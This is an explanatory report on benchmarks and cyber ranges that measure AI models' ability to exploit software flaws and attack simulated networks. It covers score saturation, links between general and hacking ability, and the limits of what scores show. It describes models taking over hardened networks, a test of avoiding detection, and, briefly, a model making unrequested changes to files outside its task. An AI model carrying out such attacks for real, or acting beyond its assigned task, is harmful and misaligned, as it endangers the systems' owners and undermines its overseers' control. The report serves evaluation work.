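A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner doesn't want. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Benchmarks of exploit development use flaws from real software, most of them already known and repaired. They differ mainly in what the model is given at the start and what it has to achieve.

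CyberGym requires the least from a model. The model receives a description of a past flaw and the code from before the repair, and must produce an input that crashes the old version but leaves the repaired one running normally. Comparing the two versions shows that the model triggered this particular flaw and didn't crash the program in some other way. The benchmark covers 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. The best model in its first tests, GPT-5 with reasoning, reproduced 22% of those it tried.

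CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications. The model succeeds if it achieves any one of eight harmful outcomes, such as reading a protected file or logging in as an administrator. Evaluators can give the model a description of the flaw, in which case the score mostly reflects skill at exploitation, or withhold it, so that the model must also find the flaw. Early agents succeeded on at most 10% of the applications without a description and about 13% with one. Without a description, they failed mostly because they explored too little.

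ExploitGym gives the model an input that already triggers a flaw, and the model must turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. It proves success by recovering a hidden string. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5 and 54 for GPT-5.4. With the standard defences of real software switched on, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45. The total of 157 measures skill at exploiting an unprotected flaw, while 45 is closer to what the model could do against a properly configured program.

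SCONE-Bench measures success in money. It uses 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that were robbed between 2020 and 2025. A model must increase its own balance on a simulated blockchain. Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, taking a simulated $550 million. Models could have learned the original attacks from public accounts, so the designers also separated out contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of these 20 contracts. The sample is small, but this success rate makes it unlikely that the models were mainly remembering published attacks.

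ExploitBench measures how far a model can take a single flaw. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University chose 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript code in the Chrome browser. For each, the model receives a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The grader checks for 16 achievements, which range from reaching the flawed code, through crashing the engine, to taking full control of what it runs. CAISI reports the percentage of the available achievements that a model collects over all 41 flaws. In July 2026, it published these results alongside scores on its puzzles:

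| Model | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 65.6% ± 2.8 | 57.2% ± 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 40.7% ± 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.4% ± 3.0 | 38.1% ± 1.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3% ± 2.9 | 21.4% ± 0.9 |

GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzles, by a margin small enough to be due to chance, but 16.5 points lower on ExploitBench. An evaluator who used only the puzzles would have missed Mythos Preview's lead. GPT-5.5 was 22 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the puzzles but less than three points ahead on ExploitBench.

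Partial credit can also hide how often a model takes full control, which is the result that matters most. A model could collect half the achievements by getting halfway with every flaw or by taking full control with half of them, and the second is far more dangerous. In the benchmark's first published tests, Mythos Preview achieved full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models, including GPT-5.5, achieved it on any. The scores of 57% and 41% don't show this gap, though they come from a separate run from the full-control counts.

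ExploitBench covers one engine, V8, in one family of browsers. V8 is a demanding target, and Google offered a $10,000 reward for the first working exploit of each of the flaws in the benchmark, so success is strong evidence of skill. It is weaker evidence of skill at attacking web applications or company networks. Because the model receives the patch, the score does not show whether the model could have found the flaw by itself.

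### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges test whether a model can combine such skills. UK AISI's The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must reach a protected internal database and copy data from it. UK AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes nine milestones that group the steps, so evaluators can score partial progress as well as completion.

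Many steps depend on earlier ones, so a model that can do 31 of them may still get stuck at the fifth. A high score is evidence that the model can plan, keep track of what it has found over a long period and recover from mistakes. UK AISI reports both the average number of steps and the number of complete attacks. The average is useful while no model finishes. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed 16 steps on average but never finished. But the steps vary in difficulty, so a model that averages 16 is not necessarily half as capable as one that finishes.

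When a model fails partway through a long chain of steps, its ability at the later steps remains unknown. Cooling Tower, UK AISI's second range, simulates an industrial control system, according to The Decoder. The first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computer sections, so the institute could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial equipment.

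Other groups have built ranges that can vary the target. Multi-Host Bench has 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each, ten of them modelled on real incidents such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. It separately measures whether a model captured at least one valuable target, in how many attempts it did so, and what share of all the targets it found, which a single completion rate would combine. For example, a model that takes the same database in every attempt is reliable but may have missed the rest of the network.

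*AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced a set of ranges that anyone can use. The models tested completed a fair share of realistic tasks, including exploiting real web vulnerabilities and advancing through company-like networks. But they missed hidden parts of the target and struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in. Their results also varied widely between runs, so evaluators need many runs to compare two models, and each run is expensive.

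### Tests on real systems

The designers of a puzzle or a conventional range plant the weaknesses themselves, so they know that a solution exists and roughly how hard it is. *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark whose designers lack this knowledge. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, uses real phones, routers, and software such as databases, all with their normal defences. It plants no flaws in them and does not tell the model where to look.

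Each challenge specifies the target system, the model's starting position and the objective, such as reading a protected file or gaining access to a phone's contacts. The system reveals a hidden string only when the model achieves the objective. The model chooses its own method, and it may succeed by finding a flaw nobody knew about. Irregular says that models have found such flaws in several widely used systems, and that it is reporting them to the companies responsible.

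Challenges without a known solution are harder to score. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the strength of the defences and how closely experts have already examined the code, and sorts the challenges into four bands from Easy to Elite. It then checks these predictions against how models performed. It also plants markers that reveal partial progress, such as an app with a unique name on a phone whose browser has no legitimate way to see which apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the objective. Because any single prediction may be wrong, Irregular judges ability over the whole suite.

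Real systems also change. Once a company publishes a patch, a task that tested whether a model could discover a flaw tests whether it can exploit a known one. Irregular therefore dates each version of the benchmark and compares only models that it ran on the same version at the same time. Results from June and September are not comparable, even on the same version, because information published in between may have made the tasks easier. The benchmark is thus better evidence of what a model can do now than of how fast models are improving. UK AISI uses fixed puzzles and a fixed budget to measure that improvement.

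### How models outgrew the tests in 2026

Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench in April 2026, less than two years after the best model had solved seven of its tasks. CAISI now lists Cybench and CVE-Bench as historical benchmarks. It uses them to help place older models on its long-term chart but no longer includes them in its current results.

The Last Ones stayed unsolved for only a little longer. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps. UK AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six could be due to chance, since each version had only ten attempts, but the first success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would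 soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

Scores on exploit development rose over the summer. UK AISI and CAISI also charted ExploitBench scores in their July assessment of Kimi K3. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models. If these are ExploitBench scores, as seems likely, the leading models had already passed Mythos Preview's 57.2%.

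In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. This figure is probably not comparable with CAISI's. According to MindFort, a security company, OpenAI's test required the model to achieve full control on 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities, whereas CAISI uses 41 and gives partial credit. A perfect score under the stricter rule is still remarkable, because no public model had achieved full control of V8 in the benchmark's first tests.

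OpenAI also rebuilt the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The drop from 100% to 39% may have occurred because the model had learned about the older flaws in training, or because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but either way, the original test could no longer measure the model's limits.

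Some tests of single skills also left little room for higher scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of short challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%, and 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51%. These results suggest a moderate improvement in the first two skills and none in evasion.

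### Zero Energy

UK AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, showed a much larger difference between the same two models. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker.

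*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the technical report. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that guards individual machines. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, but has no network account. It succeeds if it recovers the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. It receives no guidance beyond this objective.

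*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate from about 74% to 100%, so the result does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra would never fail. It does rule out luck as the explanation for the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol. Because of how the steps in a range combine, a modest gain on short tasks can take a model from failing every run to solving every run.

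UK AISI also observed behaviour that it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is evidence that they were doing something closer to security research than to following known procedures. A puzzle with an intended solution would have been less likely to elicit this behaviour. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

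The conditions favoured the models in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no human or AI defenders to notice an intruder and respond. UK AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

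A misconfigured router in the range also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They therefore skipped a stage that the designers had meant them to complete, so Zero Energy provides little evidence about whether they could have completed it. The models still had to defeat the hardened systems after reaching the internal services, and the mistake does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed, assuming it faced the same network.

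"Hardened" has no fixed meaning either. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model took over a network that UK AISI had hardened. The findings are compatible because Irregular tested different systems with different defences. Judging whether a particular network is safe therefore requires comparing its defences with those in the test.

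For models at this level, completion rates on Zero Energy are now as uninformative as scores on Cybench, but time and cost still separate the two models that solved it. Zorz gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Completion rates of 12 out of 12 and 11 out of 11 don't show the newer model's improvement in speed and cost.

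## How far does general capability predict cyber capability?

Zero Energy took five months to build, and the newest models already solve it. If general scores predicted hacking ability accurately, evaluators could reserve such effort for a few models and estimate the others' hacking ability from their general scores. Whether that would be safe depends partly on how many separate abilities a model's benchmark scores reflect.

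### One general ability or several correlated ones

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Statisticians explain such patterns with factors, which are unobserved abilities that influence several scores.

If a single general factor explained all the scores, each model would have one underlying ability, and benchmarks would differ only in their difficulty and in how sharply they separate models. An evaluator who knew a model's general score would then learn nothing more about its hacking from its mathematics score. If there are several correlated factors, models have distinct abilities that tend to rise together, perhaps because developers improve them together. A general score still predicts hacking, but some models hack consistently better or worse across hacking tests than their general scores predict.

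Even a strong correlation between general and cyber ability leaves room for exceptions. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all the models of the past several years. General ability then accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in cyber ability. The typical error in predicting a model's cyber ability from its general score is √(1 − 0.81), or 44%, of the spread in cyber ability among models. That is almost half the typical error an evaluator would make by guessing the average for every model.

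The correlation also shrinks when the models are similar in general ability. Much of the 0.9 would come from comparing old models with new ones, which are better at nearly everything. If general ability varied only a third as much among this year's leading models as among all the models, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.57 among the leading ones. Evaluators mostly compare leading models, where general scores would predict cyber capability less well.

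Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested which explanation fits real data. They took more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, with results on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They proposed six possible structures and fitted each one to many random samples of questions. They then checked how well each structure reproduced the correlations among questions, and how well it predicted answers that they had held back. Four of the six show the main result:

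| Structure | Assumption | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Prediction of held-back answers (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent abilities | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | A single ability explains everything the benchmarks share | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Correlated abilities | One ability per benchmark, free to rise and fall together | 0.05 | 0.73 |
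| General plus specific abilities | One general ability, and one extra ability per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A statistical model with only independent abilities predicted the answers well but could not explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. One with a single general ability did fairly well at both, and one that added specific abilities to the general one did best overall, so both kinds of ability matter. General ability rose reliably with model size, while most of the specific abilities barely changed. Some training choices pushed specific abilities in opposite directions. For example, models tuned to follow instructions were better at following them than their general ability would suggest, but worse on MuSR, a test of looser, multi-step reasoning.

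When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models again by general ability alone, about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place in that group. General ability is thus a better guide to a model's broad standing than to which model is best. The leaderboard may exaggerate this difference, because many entries are modified copies of the same few models and differ only slightly. The study makes it plausible that a separate cyber ability exists, but none of its six benchmarks tests hacking, so it can't show how large that ability would be.

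### Adding more abilities to the general index

In August 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four. They wanted to put people and models on the same scale, and a single score couldn't do this. Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. In the extended version, the expected score on a benchmark is

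score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θ values are a model's abilities, and the four weights, a₁ to a₄, measure how much the benchmark depends on each. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and c is the score from random guessing, which is 0.25 for questions with four options. Two models with different abilities can get the same score here, because a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

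The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depended on it most. The first covers abstract puzzles, the second scientific knowledge and reasoning, the third long tasks in which a model acts in steps, and the last older question-answering tests. This version was much better than a version with one ability at predicting scores left out of the calculation. Some of the improvement may come from the nine groups of people in the data, since people were the reason a single scale had failed.

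The results are less stable than those of the original index. The method must estimate four abilities for each test-taker, but only 6% of the possible scores exist, and a typical test-taker has about six. Repeated runs at first found different sets of abilities. They agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 mostly older models differently. None of the four abilities is specific to hacking, but with so few scores, this is only weak evidence that there is no separate cyber ability.

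The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) applied a similar method to individual questions, testing 100 models on 16 reasoning and safety benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Two dimensions consistently dominated the results, general reasoning and safety (Wiggers, *BenchMIRT*). Safety itself seems to have several parts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

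A model that refuses a hacking task gets the same zero as a model that can't do it. Its cyber score can therefore be lower than its general reasoning scores would predict, even if it has the skill. Evaluators avoid this by counting refusals separately or by testing a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

### Predicting scores on tasks a model has not attempted

A general score is most useful to an evaluator if it predicts results on tests that a model hasn't taken. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, measured how well this works. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding and multiple choice. In each trial, they used 55 models to learn about the questions and treated the other ten as new.

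The method chose each question for a new model based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 tasks the model had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. It included a general ability and three further ones, and it predicted better than a version with a single ability. This advantage grew as the questions came from a wider range of tasks, as one would expect if models have several abilities.

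The study supports using 16 questions to predict a new model's score on an established cyber test. The 112 tasks were new to the ten models, but the other 55 had already done them, and their results provided information about how hard each task was and which abilities it required. Nobody has that information about a newly built cyber range, or about one that every earlier model failed.

The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which now make up the frontier, although a preliminary check suggested that the results apply to them too. An average error of 7 points over 112 tasks could also include an error of 30 points on one of them. That might not matter to a company choosing a model for office work, but an institute worried about one dangerous skill might care only about the error on that skill.

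### Evidence that hacking follows general skill

There are good reasons to expect general capability to predict cyber capability closely. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out why a program behaves as it does, write new code and try again when it fails, and ordinary software engineering requires the same skills. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking skill as a by-product of general gains, and other developers' models could develop similar skill without their aiming for it.

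Moonshot AI's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, is partly consistent with this. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with more training. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Practising those tasks is a form of security training, whatever the developer's purpose, so "by-product" may overstate how much of the skill came from general ability alone.

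UK AISI's estimates of the doubling times for cyber and software tasks are close, which also suggests a link. But two abilities can grow at similar speeds without one causing the other, for example because developers spend more on both each year. A better test is whether models that are unusually good at software for their release date are also unusually good at hacking.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and V4 in the same order on security puzzles as on its overall rating. The comparison covers only three models, and some of the agreement is automatic because the puzzles carried a fifth of the weight in the rating. CAISI also put V4 about eight months behind the frontier overall, whereas UK AISI found that it performed about as well on cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before V4. The two institutes used different tests, so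 the three-month difference could reflect their choice of tasks as much as V4's abilities.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a separate cyber index. The index had followed a roughly linear trend since early 2025, so Epoch AI could express a model's score as how many months it was ahead of that trend. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

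Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and UK AISI's ranges. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the benchmark's maximum score. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17% of all 898 tasks but 27% of those that Epoch AI considered achievable. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

Mythos Preview's general score is needed to tell whether its seven-month lead over the cyber trend means that hacking has separated from general ability. If the model was also about seven months ahead of the general trend, one broad improvement would explain both leads. If it was on the general trend, something specific to hacking must have improved. The wide interval makes the two cases hard to tell apart, since a general lead of only three or four months would still be compatible with a single cause.

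The general and cyber scores also have to come from the same version of the model. Epoch AI points out that evaluators tested two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one from partway through development and the much stronger one that partners received in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, which explains some of the disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was a breakthrough. Comparing a general score from one version with a cyber score from the other could show a gap that neither version has.

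Progress also varies among cyber skills. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a jump in exploit development but weaker evidence of one in finding flaws, for which it knew of no unsaturated public benchmark. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier AI tools, which had reportedly searched the same code. One program is limited evidence, particularly one with few flaws left to find. Still, the same general progress may have improved one hacking skill much more than another, and an index made mostly of exploit benchmarks will mainly reflect exploitation.

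### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a model whose general results overestimated its hacking ability. It did well on general benchmarks in July 2026, but NIST reports that it did not gain full control with any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The most cyber-capable models gained full control with an average of 20.

The Decoder discusses distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, as one possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training on the best outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on outputs about general knowledge, programming and tool use, the training data would have included few working exploits, and the model's general scores could have risen without an equal rise in hacking ability. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and it assumes the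 allegation is true.

Three months later, most of the weakness had gone. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built by giving Kimi K3 much more training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from this training so that a freely available model would not extend what attackers could do. Moonshot also trained a version with that material included and compared the two on its own test of exploit development.

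The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with normal defences on. According to Maier, the model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must run code of its own choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

This is better evidence about the link than a correlation, because the two new versions differ mainly in their security training. Removing that training lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the total gain of 57. The share is somewhat larger, about a quarter, on the log-odds scale of item response theory, where a change near 100% counts for more. On either scale most of the improvement remained, so general training in coding and problem-solving seems to have produced most of the new hacking skill. This supports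 Anthropic's account of its own model.

However, the removal was incomplete, because both versions started from Kimi K3, which had already learned whatever its original training data contained about security. General coding tasks can also teach skills that hackers need, such as working out why a program crashes. The experiment therefore measures the effect of withholding further security training from a model that already knew the subject. A model that had never read about security might do much worse. Outsiders also can't check the figures, because the test is Moonshot's own.

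General benchmarks did not show how much hacking ability improved from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's internal test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%, a gain of about 5 points. The exploit score rose by 48 points. The two tests differ in difficulty and in how steeply scores rise with capability, so these figures don't prove that hacking improved more than coding. But an evaluator who saw only the coding result would have had little reason to expect the exploit score to more than double.

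### What the cyber ranges showed about Kimi K3.1 Pro

UK AISI then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. Martin (2026) reports the results in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On Doing Life, a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version of the range, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model solved Zero Energy.

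Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The results do show that both models can sometimes complete a many-step attack. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level, about four months after Mythos 5 came out. The model caught up with the leading closed models of June even though security material had been removed.

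General results predicted cyber performance less well for Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because they favoured the model that did worse on Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot also reported that its model scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, by 65.7% to 58.2%. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 of its completed runs, while Kimi K3.1 Pro never solved it.

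Several things could explain the reversal. Moonshot removed security training, and OpenAI may have included more of it. The models may also differ in how well they sustain work over many hours, which short coding tasks would not reveal. The general index may have given a lot of weight to fields in which Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-6 Astra was tested with OpenAI's safeguards off and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's cyber tasks.

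### What specialised security training adds

Developers can train a general model further on security tasks. This would help only a little if hacking depended mostly on general ability, but if hacking were a largely separate ability, a small model trained this way might beat a much larger general one.

Moonshot's experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much security material adds to a model that is already strong. Including it raised the score from 81% to 90.5%. This halved the share of tasks the model failed, from 19% to 9.5%, which an attacker or a defender might well notice. The gain is still small compared with the one the released model had already made over Kimi K3. The estimate may also be too low for weaker models, which have more left to learn, and for tests further from saturation.

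Epoch AI notes a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that good security work doesn't require the largest models. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is also easier than discovering it. The claim is therefore reasonable evidence that small models have useful security knowledge, but poor evidence that they could search a large program or carry out an attack alone.

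A fair test would compare a specialised model with the general model it is based on. Both would have the same tools and token budget, and the test would use security flaws disclosed after both had finished training. It would also record refusals, because developers often make security versions more willing to help with attacks, which could raise their scores without any increase in skill.

### How a steady trend can hide a sudden jump

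General ability can improve steadily while success at long attacks changes abruptly. The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each step, and any failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is 0.9 multiplied by itself 32 times:

0.9³² ≈ 0.034, or about 3%

If the chance per step rises to 99%, the result is

0.99³² ≈ 0.725, or about 72%

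A gain of 9 percentage points on each step makes the whole attack about 21 times as likely to succeed, but a benchmark of single steps would show only a 9-point improvement in a model that was already good.

The one-parameter formula of item response theory shows what happens if ability rises at a constant rate. In the table, every step has the same difficulty, and the model's ability rises by one unit with each row.

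| Ability minus difficulty | Success on one step | Success on all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | under 0.01% | 3 |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 7 |
| 3 | 95% | 21% | 16 |
| 4 | 98% | 56% | 24 |
| 5 | 99% | 81% | 29 |

Success on a single step rises more slowly as it approaches 100%, while success on the whole attack hardly changes at first and then climbs from 2% to 56% within two rows. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is about 2.6 units above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed the frontier by eight months, so the frontier has recently gained about one unit every three months. If attack steps behaved like CAISI's benchmark tasks, that climb would take about half a year, with general capability improving at the same rate as before.

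The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model gets no second chance, and neither is true of real attacks. A model that notices a failure can often try again. If it gets one retry with the same 90% chance of success, its chance of completing a step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99%, and its chance of finishing all the steps rises from 3% to 72%. Getting better at noticing mistakes could therefore help as much as a large improvement in hacking technique. Retries help much less if the model lacks the necessary skill, because it will probably fail again for the same reason.

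Without independence, a model that succeeds 90% of the time on every step could finish anywhere from none to 90% of its runs. It would finish 90% if all the failures fell in the same tenth of the runs, and none if every run contained at least one failure. A model that lacks a single skill might always complete 29 of the steps but never the other three, so it would average 91% per step and never finish a run. Strength in other skills can't make up for the missing one here, whereas it could in the formula with four abilities.

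Results from The Last Ones suggest that its steps are not equally hard. If they were, Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should have finished about 22% of its attempts, but it finished none. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and should have finished about 25%, but it finished 10%. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and should have finished about 46%, but it finished 30%. Each shortfall could be chance, but all three are in the same direction, as they would be if later steps were harder than earlier ones.

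The same arithmetic applies to Moonshot's data removal. If the removal lowered a model's success rate on each step of a long attack from 98% to 96%, its chance of completing 32 steps would fall from 52% to 27%. The removal could therefore have a large effect on a range even if its effect on single exploits looked small. Moonshot could test this by running both versions of the model on the same range.

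Evaluators who record only completed attacks may get little warning of a jump. In the second row of the table, a model has an 84% chance of failing all ten attempts, so its result would probably look the same as a much weaker model's. In the next row, the chance of at least one success is 91%. The average number of steps rises from 3 to 7 to 16 over the same period, so an institute tracking it would see the improvement before the first complete attack.

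## When does a score fail to show what a model can do?

A model that fails all ten attempts at a cyber range may lack the skill to attack the network, but it would get the same score if it ran out of tokens or refused to continue. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users think it measures. The idea comes from human exams, where a mathematics test full of long word problems partly measures reading.

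### From a score to a claim about the world

People who use a benchmark result make two inferences. They first use the score to infer an ability, such as skill at exploiting browser flaws. They then use that ability to infer something about the world, such as that criminals could use the model to attack hospitals.

A model's score can fall even as its ability rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example from FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 software tasks. Fable 5.1 met more of the criteria for correct code when it reasoned for longer, but its overall score peaked at the medium reasoning setting. At higher settings it sometimes made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment to a neighbouring file, and the grader fails any solution that touches files outside the task. The score is useful to a company that wants code it can accept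 without editing, but anyone who used it to measure programming skill would wrongly conclude that more reasoning makes the model worse.

General scores are weakest as evidence of how well a model will do real-world work. An index pools many benchmarks, which limits the effect of a mistake in one but doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. For example, most benchmark tasks have clear answers, unlike much real work. METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, found it especially strong where objective feedback was plentiful and below expert level where tasks required more judgement. METR tentatively thinks that much AI research involves sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations usually provide. If so, a high score would overstate how much of that research the model could do alone.

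Cyber suites have tasks that resemble the real activity more closely, though most of their simulated networks lack defenders. The inference from score to ability is weaker, because a tight budget, a poor scaffold or a refusal can stop a capable model at many points in a long attack, and most suites of long tasks are small.

A high score on a shallow cybersecurity test may not carry over to practical tasks. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that models scored about 70% on security questions but succeeded in only 20 to 40% of contests in which they had to attack opponents' systems while defending their own. The tests differ in difficulty, so the size of the gap means little. Still, the knowledge score alone would have given an evaluator no good reason to expect success in the contests.

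According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much. Evaluators can also make statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to other contexts. A failure doesn't set an upper limit on capability, since a better prompt or a larger budget might have changed the result. Even a success is evidence of an ability only if the model used that ability to complete the task.

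### Contamination and known solutions

Evaluators can reduce the risk of contamination by using material published after a model's training data ends, but the dates are sometimes too close. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 49 research-level mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026, and the model solved 91% of them without tools. Its training data also runs to June 2026. Anthropic did not check for overlap and says it cannot rule out some contamination.

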